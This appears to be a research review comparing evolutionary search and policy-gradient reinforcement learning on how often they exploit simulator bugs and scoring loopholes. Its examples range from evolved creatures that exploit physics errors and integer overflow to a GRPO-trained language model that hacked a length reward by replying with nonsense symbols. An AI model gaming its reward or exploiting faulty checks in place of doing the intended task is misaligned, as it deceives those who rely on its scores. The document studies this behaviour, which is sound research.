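In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubes, some passive and some that swell and shrink at a fixed rhythm, like muscle. The robots have no separate controller, so their movement depends entirely on how the materials are arranged. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes. Some robots evolved to have only a few cubes. Their lowest cubes then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

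If the correcting force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, a cube that has sunk to a depth $d$ gains $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$ of spurious energy. A cube moving down at speed $v$ can sink as far as $v\,\Delta t$ in one step, so doubling the time step can quadruple this energy. To stop this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

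In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to write control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These controllers produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score to braking that would have been disastrous in reality.

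NERO is a video game in which robots evolve while the player trains them. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

Commercial physics engines had similar weaknesses. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on one in 1999 and early 2000, as described in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Some creatures evolved movements too forceful for the engine to resolve at its time step of 0.05 seconds. The numerical errors grew until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped simulating any creature that exploded or triggered too many of the engine's warnings. They don't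 say whether exploding would have earned a high score, but it might have, because most of their scores depended on how far a creature moved.

### Correct physics and a wrong measure

Other stories in the collection often appear alongside these but don't involve a simulator bug. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep going. A real tower would fall over too, so the loophole was in the scoring, and Sims closed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

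Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and they exploited loopholes in two successive scoring methods. He first scored the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. One creature evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and earned a score nearly ten times that of the earlier jumpers.

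Taylor and Massey had the same problem when evolving swimmers. Some started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Others gave a single push and coasted. These tricks scored well in the early generations, and the population often failed to progress to continuous swimming.

Some cases are harder to classify. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The algorithm put every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this under badly specified fitness functions, but this report counts it as an environment bug because the model got the physics wrong.

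A bug can also make a task harder without creating anything to exploit. In one experiment with a simulated robot arm, a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before but still produced an arm that could reach its target. The arm repeatedly whipped its elbow around, and the momentum turned the whole robot.

Lehman and colleagues think that the most common surprises in digital evolution come from a badly chosen score, not a bug. Counting every strange creature as a bug would therefore overstate how often evolution finds them.

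### What made the bugs easy to reach

The five main physics exploits come from systems that allowed the search to change different things.

| Case | What evolved | What brought the bug within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Body and controller | Small parts that could twitch quickly |
| Sims's jumpers | Body and controller | Body parts whose corners could collide |
| Cheney's soft robots | Body only | A body small enough to lengthen the time step |
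| Feldt's aircraft brake | Control software | Forces large enough to overflow |
| NERO's robots | Controller | Movement against a wall |

Three of the five cases involve evolved bodies. Developers usually test a simulator on the bodies they expect, such as a robot with limbs of reasonable size. A search that can change the body soon tries others, including large torsos with tiny limbs, and each is a new test of the collision and integration code. Feldt's brake and the NERO robots show that a search can find bugs even when the body is fixed.

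The search could exploit the simulator even more directly with the soft robots, because their size determined the time step, so changing their size in effect adjusted a simulator setting. If the researchers had fixed the time step, shrinking the body would not have made the physics less accurate.

How a genome describes a body also matters. Sims's creatures grew from short sets of instructions that could reuse a part many times, so one mutation could change several limbs. Cheney and colleagues built bodies from cubes and compared a compact description of this kind with one that lists every cube. The compact description is a small network that takes a cube's coordinates and returns its material, or empty space. The list needs 5,000 numbers for a 10×10×10 grid.

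A small change to the network can empty most of the grid, which would take hundreds of separate changes to the list. Evolution with the list barely improved the robots over 1,000 generations, while evolution with the network produced much faster ones, though the two evolutionary algorithms were not identical. The researchers measured speed, not bugs, but the comparison shows that the way a body is described strongly affects what a search can find.

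The size of the runs also suggests that some of these bugs were easy to find. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth unchanged and stopped after 50 to 100 generations, so a run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different creatures. If the runs that found the bugs were of similar size, finding them probably didn't require a one-in-a-billion accident.

Twitching may also have improved gradually, because even a slight twitch gains a creature some energy and faster twitching gains more. Any method that follows a rising score, including policy gradients, could learn this. With Feldt's overflow, the score probably improved more abruptly, since more force should have made it worse until the number overflowed.

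Policy-gradient training, like evolution, doesn't need a smooth reward. It can learn from the sudden jump in score caused by an overflow in the simulator if one of its sampled actions is extreme enough to trigger the overflow.

Whether a search method ever samples an action that triggers a bug depends partly on the limits developers put on the controller's outputs. A non-physics example comes from a 1997 class tournament in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved network could output extremely large coordinates, and it learned to open with a move very far away. Its opponents tried to expand their copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. If the outputs had been limited to nearby squares, no training method could have found this trick.

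Sims carried the top fifth of each generation forward unchanged, as did Taylor and Massey, and this probably helped exploits survive. Copying a creature unchanged preserves even an exploit with delicate timing, provided that the simulator has no randomness and always starts the creature in the same position. It does not explain why the search found the exploit in the first place.

### Learning a body by gradient

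Letting a gradient method design the body would better test whether the search space matters more than the optimizer. Ha (2018) did something close to this in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, using one algorithm to learn both the controller's weights and the dimensions of the robot's limbs.

One of Ha's robots, the Ant, has 36 adjustable body measurements. Another, a two-legged walker, has eight: the length and width of each of its four leg segments. Ha let each measurement vary by up to 75% from its original value. Across ten runs, the Ant's average score rose from 3,139 with the standard body to 5,267 with a learned one. In one run on a difficult course with obstacles and pits, the walker learned the task in 30% of the usual time. It generally developed longer, thinner legs, a reasonable way to get over obstacles.

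When Ha removed the limits, the algorithm produced an extremely tall walker that finished the course by falling over and landing at the exit. Sims's falling tower had used the same strategy more than twenty years earlier, with a different algorithm. Both cases exploit a loophole in the task rather than a simulator bug, since a real walker of that height would also cover a lot of ground by falling. Ha acknowledges that the method can produce unrealistic designs without the 75% limit.

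This is good evidence that the search space matters, because the learning algorithm stayed the same while the limits on the body changed. It is less useful for comparing evolution with policy gradients. Ha called his algorithm a population-based policy gradient and took it from the original REINFORCE paper, but it adds noise to the parameters rather than the actions. Each generation, it tests 192 sets of parameters on 16 episodes each. Ha notes that OpenAI ES is closely based on the same part of that paper. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm very close to OpenAI ES finds this loophole, but it doesn't show that PPO would.

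PPO would have a harder time learning the body, because the body is set once, at the start of an episode, while the controller acts at every step. If the choice of body counts as an action, PPO has to judge it by the result of the whole episode. Ha notes that this makes the reward sparser and gives population-based methods an advantage. This difference affects how easily the methods learn bodies, not how easily they find physics bugs. Ha left the comparison with other reinforcement-learning algorithms to future work.

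### Physics exploits by PPO

Agents trained with PPO can also exploit faulty physics when their bodies are fixed. The list *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a PPO agent that learned to slip through the walls of a level in *Sonic*, which let it keep moving right and score more. This closely resembles the NERO case, where the learners also had fixed bodies and got past walls that should have stopped them. The list also describes how OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, also trained with PPO, launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Other agents used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

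Robot assembly is a more carefully measured case, but weaker evidence of an exploit. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to push pegs into holes with only about half a millimetre of clearance. At the speed they needed, the simulator couldn't completely prevent solid parts from overlapping. They warn that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions like these to gain reward, and then fail on a real robot.

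Their solution was to change how PPO learned from each episode instead of fixing the simulator. After an episode, a program sampled 1,000 points on or inside the peg and measured how deeply any of them had sunk into the material around the hole. If the greatest depth $d$ was more than 1 mm, PPO ignored the episode's return. Otherwise, it multiplied the return by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon_d),$$

where $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the overlap increases. An episode with no overlap keeps its full return.

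Tang and colleagues tested four versions of the training, with 1,000 trials for each of five random seeds. Neither discarding the bad episodes nor reducing their returns raised the success rate above 40% on its own. Doing both raised it to between 85% and 88%, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a successful trial.

Ordinary PPO probably didn't learn a reliable way to push the peg through solid material, because its success rate stayed below 40% even when the researchers counted every success, including those with deep overlaps. More likely, the overlaps gave PPO misleading feedback during training, perhaps by rewarding movements that only sometimes worked. Tang and colleagues did not count exploits, so their results can't confirm this.

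With this method, developers can stop an exploit from spreading even if the agent keeps finding it. If PPO discards an episode's return, that episode can't make its actions more likely. An evolutionary algorithm could do the same by giving overlapping designs a score of zero. Sims already discarded creatures whose parts overlapped at the start and couldn't be separated.

Reinforcement learning methods outside the policy-gradient family have produced similar cases. The same list describes a simulated running robot trained with a model-based method, which plans using a learned model of the world. Training the robot to maximize its speed produced an overflow error, similar to what happened with Feldt's brake, though no body or controller evolved.

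### What collections of stories can establish

These cases show that both kinds of training can exploit faulty physics, but not how often either does. Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts come from the people who did the work, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked, so there is little reason to doubt that the events happened. But nobody submitted a story about a run in which the creatures learned to walk without exploiting a bug.

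They also did not send the request to reinforcement-learning researchers. Suppose that 5% of projects encounter a physics exploit, whichever method they use. If organisers ask the people behind 1,000 evolution projects, all of whom reply, and nobody who works on policy gradients, they will get 50 stories about evolution and none about policy gradients. Evolution will then look far more prone to exploiting bugs.

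The lack of bug stories in ordinary papers is also weak evidence of how often bugs are exploited. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the successful version. Researchers who use PPO have the same reasons to leave out their failed attempts.

The age of the simulators could also distort the comparison. Sims wrote his own physics code in the early 1990s, and Taylor and Massey found that a later version of the commercial engine they used was much more stable. PPO dates from 2017, long after the earliest simulators. If those simulators had more bugs, there would be more reports of evolution exploiting them even if it were no better at finding bugs.

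Victoria Krakovna's list of examples, introduced in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, draws on a wider range of research. It gathers examples from several earlier lists and covers both reinforcement learning and evolution. It is meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution, so it also leaves out uneventful runs. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which covers both bugs and loopholes.

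A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. It has columns for the description, authors and source, but none for the optimizer. Some descriptions name the method and others only mention an "agent". For example, the Road Runner entry omits A3C, and the entry about the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge omits PPO. The entry for Ha's tall walker calls it an "RL agent", though his algorithm is very close to an evolution strategy.

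A rough count is still possible from the titles, descriptions and cited sources. Evolution appears in 25 of the 62 entries. The count of physics exploits below includes every entry in which a learner benefited from numerical overflow or from faulty forces, collisions or contact sensing in a simulated world. It leaves out one entry about a robot arm that moved a table instead of the block on it, because the description doesn't make clear whether the simulator was at fault.

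| Physics exploits in the list | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 8 | 4 |
| Entries that don't come from Lehman and colleagues | 2 | 4 |

The full list has eight evolution cases and four reinforcement-learning cases, two of which used PPO. Six of the evolution cases come from the collection that asked only evolution researchers for stories. Without those six, only two evolution cases remain, against four for reinforcement learning. The list doesn't record how many runs of each kind there were, so the counts don't give a rate of exploitation for either method.

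## Software tests that count the bugs each method finds

Researchers who test software give several methods the same program and the same amount of time, then count the bugs each one finds, a comparison the collectors of these stories could not make. The program includes an *oracle*, a check that reports when a bug has occurred, so a bug counts even if the method never triggers it again.

### Bug hunting in commercial games

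*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines evolution and reinforcement learning to test commercial games. Wuji starts with a population of random policy networks. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm varies them and selects for two goals, winning the game and exploring it. The algorithm doesn't add the goals into a single score, so a policy that explores unusually widely can survive even if it plays badly. Wuji also trains the policies with A2C to play better, since some bugs appear only after a player has completed a difficult task. In its first trials, Wuji found three bugs in commercial games that the developers hadn't known about and later confirmed.

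Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *GBGallery*, put 76 real bugs back into five games from the Chinese company NetEase. The bugs included crashes, freezes, display errors and mistakes in the games' rules or difficulty. They ran each method five times on each game, for 12 hours per run.

| Method | Bugs found per run, out of 76 | Share of game states reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.4 | 43% |
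| DQN | 14.2 | 45% |
| A2C | 12.6 | 42% |
| A2C with curiosity | 17.2 | 52% |
| Wuji | 17.6 | 50% |

Wuji came first narrowly, with 88 finds over five runs, compared with 86 for A2C with curiosity and 63 for plain A2C. Curiosity is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, much like the reward in novelty search. So a policy-gradient method that is rewarded for exploring can gain nearly all of Wuji's advantage over plain A2C. Li and colleagues ran no significance test on the bug counts. They also didn't test evolution by itself, so the study can't show how many bugs Wuji's evolutionary half would find alone. Four of Wuji's developers worked on this comparison, so a poor setup is unlikely to explain Wuji's narrow lead.

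The ranking also changed from game to game. Wuji found the most bugs in a basketball game and a tank game, but in *Justice Online*, a role-playing game with 11 bugs, it found slightly fewer than random play did. All five methods missed 36 of the 76 bugs.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm can matter far more than this. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2022) compares learning algorithms, with Wuji's evolution switched off, on a maze of 400 squares with 25 planted bugs. The agents earned reward for reaching a coin, not for finding bugs. Over 4 million steps, averaged across ten runs, Wuji's own A2C found 19% fewer bugs than A2C and PPO from standard software libraries. Three versions of DQN found between 88% and 98% fewer than Wuji's A2C. The DQN versions reached about a tenth of the maze's states,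 while the library versions of A2C and PPO reached nearly half.

In the NetEase games, however, DQN found more bugs than plain A2C. Either evolution or reinforcement learning could therefore find more bugs in a comparison, depending on which algorithm is used for each and who programmed it.

A population of policies can also play repetitively. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compares Wuji with testers built on language models in two commercial games. Wuji triggered all the crashes in one game but reached only about 30% of the crash points in the other. It tended to settle on one route, while the language-model agents varied their play and were more likely to expose places where the game stalls.

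Game companies also use reinforcement learning without evolution. Bergdahl and colleagues (2020) built such a tester at EA, a large games publisher, with a user-defined reward. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues report that agents in the test levels earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost it for moving away. EA says that the method increases test coverage and can uncover exploits and bugs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that EA used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, and kept scripted bots for other behaviour. This evidence shows that the approach is practical, but it includes no bug count to compare with evolutionary search.

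Some testers reward code coverage, which is how much of a program's code a test runs. *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games* (2025) evolved networks to cover the code of 20 games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. Treating coverage as many separate objectives increased total coverage and significantly shortened the search. But code coverage is a poor predictor of which method will find more bugs. In GBGallery, all five methods covered between 49% and 52% of the code's branches, although Wuji found about 50% more bugs than random play. The number of game states a method reached was a somewhat better predictor.

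### Crashing simulated cars

Testers of self-driving software usually look for collisions. They control another vehicle in a simulator and try to make the driving program crash into it. A tester can exploit this task by swerving in front of the car so late that no driver could stop.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, tried to close the loophole by giving a bonus only for fair collisions. Their tester controls one vehicle on a two-lane highway and makes up to 40 choices per episode, such as changing lanes or slowing down. If it cuts in or brakes, it must have left the car behind a safe gap. When both cars travel at the same speed $v$, in metres per second, that gap is

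$$0.2v + 5 \text{ metres},$$

or 10 metres at 90 kilometres an hour. A fair collision earns 30 points, while one that breaks the rule brings a penalty. The tester also earns a little at each step for being dangerously close.

Humeniuk and colleagues compared several methods on each of two driving programs. The methods included random actions, a genetic algorithm that searched for a fixed list of actions, and DQN, which chooses each action based on the two cars' positions. They had also tried PPO, but DQN consistently did better.

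Their own method, Dynasto, first trains DQN to cause fair collisions, then uses a genetic algorithm to replay the same actions from different starting lanes, positions and speeds. With the same evaluation budget, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more fair collisions than DQN alone.

That is a large gain with equal resources, but it doesn't show that evolution searches better. The genetic algorithm could change the starting conditions and DQN couldn't, so the extra collisions may come from that freedom, much as evolving a body made new simulator bugs reachable. The genetic algorithm also had DQN's successes to start from. There are also fewer distinct faults than collisions. When Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 collisions per driving program by the events that led to them, they found only about 12 patterns.

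An earlier dispute shows how much results can depend on how researchers count. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, a tester that combines Q-learning with a search over several goals at once, found violations of more safety requirements than random testing or search-based methods. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random testing in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 four-hour runs on each of three routes.

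A setting in the original software changed how it detected collisions. MORLOT's count used the simulator's collision sensors. By default, the count for random testing used the measured distance between objects, which often stayed just above zero when the sensors registered a collision.

| Average violations per run | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight route | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
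| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the distance check, MORLOT seemed to find three to five times as many violations as random testing. When both had sensors, they did not differ significantly in how many of the six requirements they violated.

MORLOT probably learned very little. Its table recorded each situation as 19 exact values, so new situations rarely matched earlier ones. It also spent much of its time on a requirement that was almost impossible to violate, because getting close to a violation earned a high reward.

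Giamattei and colleagues then tried DQN, which can treat similar situations alike, with the single goal of making the tested car hit the vehicle in front. With the same number of runs and the same budget, DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. All three differences were significant.

The reward explains the failure on the left turn. At each step, DQN earned more the closer the two vehicles were, and a collision earned a million points. On that route it learned to bring the vehicles close together without a collision. The million points had little effect because the agent rarely earned them. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the search-based methods, so their study compares reinforcement learning only with random testing.

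*DreamTest* (2026) found no overall winner among search algorithms for finding situations in which trained reinforcement-learning agents fail. It compared them on a parking task, a humanoid robot and a simulated car. Each method proposed 50 situations, which were then run in the simulator to confirm how many were new failures. Local search worked best on the parking task, but ranking a fresh pool of candidates and testing the most promising ones worked better on the car task.

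DreamTest uses a set of learned models to predict failures before running the simulator. It found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best competing sets of models. Its advantage over single models was significant for every search algorithm on the parking task, but several differences on the other two tasks were not significant.

Some searches did badly on the car task because they used much of their budget replaying failures that the researchers already knew about. This repetition is wasteful for a tester, but an ordinary learner keeps earning points each time it repeats an exploit.

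### Searching for bugs and meeting them by accident

Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, measured the effect of changing an agent's goal. They trained two kinds of DQN agent to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, ten of each. One kind earned 1 point for each dot it ate. The other also earned 50 points the first time in each game that it passed through any of four gates, where the researchers had placed artificial bugs. Each agent then played 1,000 games.

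| Average number of games out of 1,000 | At least one bug | All four bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DQN rewarded for dots and bugs | 971 | 879 |
| DQN rewarded for dots only | 700 | 25 |
| Random play | 24 | 1 |

The two DQN versions used the same learning algorithm, so the 35-fold difference between them in the last column comes from the reward. No two methods in GBGallery differ by nearly as much.

The agents that earned points only for dots still met at least one bug in 70% of their games, but agents regularly triggered all four bugs only when they earned points for it. With the 50-point bonus, the experiment resembles an exploit such as the blinking platforms in Q\*bert more than a search for unknown faults, because the agent can learn where the bugs are and return to them in every game.

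Tufano and colleagues also looked for real faults, in this case places where the racing game *SuperTuxKart* runs slowly. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent rewarded for both racing and finding slow spots found 173 of them, random actions found 90, and an agent rewarded only for racing found 33. Learning to score well can make an agent worse than random actions at finding faults, because it visits fewer unusual places.

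NetEase's tower-defence game displays the wrong attack strength and the wrong tower level if a player destroys all of his own towers. Only random play found these two bugs, because building towers earns reward and destroying them loses it. In *Justice Online*, random play found four bugs that every other method missed, since the learning agents tended to finish the task before reaching them. But random play missed some bugs in the tower-defence game because they involve skills that players can use only in the last 45 seconds, and it didn't survive that long.

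Testing studies therefore provide more evidence about how methods come to try an exploit than about whether they keep using it. Many of the bugs these studies count would also be useless to an ordinary learner, because a crash may end the game and a wrong number on the screen gives no reward.

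## Language models trained on one reward by evolution strategies and by policy gradient

In software testing, researchers count the bugs a method triggers, but when they fine-tune a language model, they can also see which exploits remain in the model after training. They can train the same starting model with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, using the same prompts and reward, then compare what the two resulting models have learned.

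The only published experiment of this kind that looks at reward hacking comes from Qiu and colleagues, who used ES to train every weight of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their algorithm is simpler than OpenAI ES. With $N = 30$ noisy copies per iteration, it updates the central model by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n .$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the noise of copy $n$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $Z_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy's reward exceeds the average. Each copy uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so its answer to a prompt depends only on its weights.

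$Z_n$ has the same formula as the advantage in GRPO, so a single success among 30 copies gets the same value, 5.4, as a single success among 30 answers. Qiu and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to half the noise scale, so a single successful copy moves the centre about 9% of the way toward that copy.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to give short answers. For each prompt they chose the shortest correct answer $s$, and a response $y$ earned

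$$R = -\left|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\,\right| ,$$

where $\mathrm{len}$ counts characters. Nothing in the reward checks whether the response is right.

Training used only two prompts, a request for the sum 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The expected answer to the question was "No", although "Yes" follows from the premises. The test used eight other prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, with 20 sampled responses to each.

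Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, or 60,000 responses per run. GRPO ran without a KL penalty and with ten penalty strengths $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1. ES ran with three noise scales and no penalty. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to reply with a few nonsensical symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES never did it, even without a penalty. The nonsense exploited a loophole rather than a bug, because the scoring program measured length exactly as intended.

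The table shows the settings with an average test reward above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The third column converts the reward back into characters. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

| Setting | Reward | Average error in length | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs |
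|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 characters | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 characters | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 characters | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 characters | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 characters | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
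| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 characters | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

ES earned about the same reward as GRPO while changing the model's outputs less, and its runs were much more alike. The GRPO results are noisy. Runs with a penalty of about 0.028 fell below the 0.85 cut-off, even though runs with the penalties on either side of it passed.

The averages leave out the runs that hacked, and Qiu and colleagues don't say how many there were. They do give a standard deviation for each setting, which requires at least two clean runs out of four, so one or two runs must have hacked at each of the two weakest penalties. GRPO therefore had two to four hacked runs out of eight, compared with none out of eight for ES. If both methods were equally likely to hack, all the hacked runs would come from GRPO 23% of the time if there were two, and 4% of the time if there were four. The evidence that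 ES hacks less is therefore suggestive at best.

Leaving out those runs also makes the rewards look more similar than they probably were. A model that answered all eight test prompts with a single symbol would score 0.999, well above the reward in every row of the table. So ES matched the reward of GRPO's clean runs, and the hacked runs may have scored higher than both.

A model that always gave the shortest correct answer would score exactly 1, slightly more than the hack. On the sum, "8" and a stray symbol both earn full reward. GRPO's nonsense was thus an easy way to get a score that good answers could also reach. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert provide a much stronger incentive, because they yield hundreds of times as many points as an ordinary round. The conciseness experiment doesn't test whether ES would avoid a hack that scores far higher than doing the task as intended.

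GRPO hacked the reward only under strong optimisation. At learning rates of 2×10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁶, its rewards stayed close to those of the starting model, regardless of the penalty. Most responses came close to the right length only at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ with little or no penalty, and Qiu and colleagues say that such settings often break the model.

### Two explanations for the missing hacks

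Qiu and colleagues' first explanation is that GRPO's noise enters when it samples each token, so it has many chances to pick one that happens to hack the reward.

This is plausible for a hack as short as one symbol. If the starting model replied with a lone symbol once in 10,000 responses, GRPO would sample about six such replies in 60,000. An ES copy with greedy decoding would produce one only if the noise made that symbol its most probable first token.

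The argument is weaker for longer hacks. As in the earlier example of ten moves, a long hack can be easier to reach by adding noise to the weights than by sampling each token separately. So even if the argument is right about stray symbols, ES might still find a program that overwrites its own tests.

Their other explanation is that ES averages over a neighbourhood of weights. They argue that a hacked solution usually doesn't have good solutions around it.

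But noise may not break the nonsense hack. If noise changes which symbol the model prints, the reply is still short and earns nearly full reward. A correct answer seems easier to damage, but that damage wouldn't lower this reward. To check, researchers could add ES-sized noise to one of the hacked GRPO models and see whether its reward falls.

Another useful test would be to run ES with sampled tokens instead of greedy decoding. If nonsense appeared, that would support the first explanation. If it didn't, the neighbourhood explanation would look better, since ES would still be averaging over noisy copies.

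Qiu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is noise in the weights smoothing out a jagged reward, but they call this a possible hypothesis and say that direct evidence is still needed. In their impact statement, they make the much stronger claim that ES is "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods.

### Similar accuracy with very different weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured the size of the ES neighbourhood. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, on four tasks with 200 training examples each: Countdown arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry, and yes-or-no reading questions. They used ES with a population of 30 and GRPO without a KL penalty.

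When a separate model was trained for each task, 100 iterations of ES gave about the same accuracy as GRPO on Countdown (75.1% against 74.5%) and the reading questions (87.2% against 86.6%). ES did better than GRPO on mathematics and worse on chemistry. With 300 iterations, ES did better on all four tasks.

In another experiment, one model learned the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES iterations on each. Hoy and colleagues measured how far its weights had moved from their starting values. They argue that most directions in weight space have no effect on the reward, and that ES wanders through these directions at random. For such a random walk, the distance after $T$ iterations with $d$ weights should be about

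$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Td}{N}} .$$

The third column applies this formula to their settings, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $d$ equal to 4 billion.

| Tasks completed | Distance moved by ES | Random-walk prediction | Distance moved by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.8 | 122.5 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.0 | 173.2 | 1.84 |

Nearly all of the weight change under ES is therefore noise, and only a tiny part of it improves the task. About 88% of the weights barely changed under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES.

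With the same settings, including a noise scale of 0.0015, each copy lies about 95 units from the centre, whereas GRPO moved about one unit during all its training on Countdown. ES therefore could not use a solution that worked only within one unit of its ideal weights in every direction.

Most of those 95 units lie in directions that make no difference, so they aren't strong protection against fragile hacks. Hoy and colleagues also blended the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions, and the blends performed about as well as the originals. For these tasks, at least, good solutions fill a broad region that contains both models. Hoy and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking, so nobody knows whether hacked solutions fill a similar region. If they do, averaging over a neighbourhood wouldn't steer ES away from them.

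### Low KL divergence and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues treat low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities. Hoy and colleagues found that after training on Countdown, the divergence on Countdown itself was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the conciseness experiment. But ES changed the model's outputs more than GRPO did on tasks the model wasn't being trained on. In the mathematics stage, ES shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

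By the end of the sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. The amount of drift varied widely across the three seeds.

Forgetting was clearer in a smaller model. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. After 500 iterations, the weights had moved about 1,000 times as far under ES as under GRPO.

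This is what a random walk would produce. Once the model has learned the task, further iterations add noise to the weights without improving anything. Stopping early should help, and Hoy and colleagues found much less damage with 100 iterations per task than with 300.

Abdi and colleagues used the ES code from Qiu and colleagues but did not reproduce ES's large lead over reinforcement learning on Countdown. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons across two small models and four tasks, usually by a few points. The largest gap was on Countdown with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement between the two studies. The conciseness result depends on how well the researchers set up GRPO, so the same concern applies to it.

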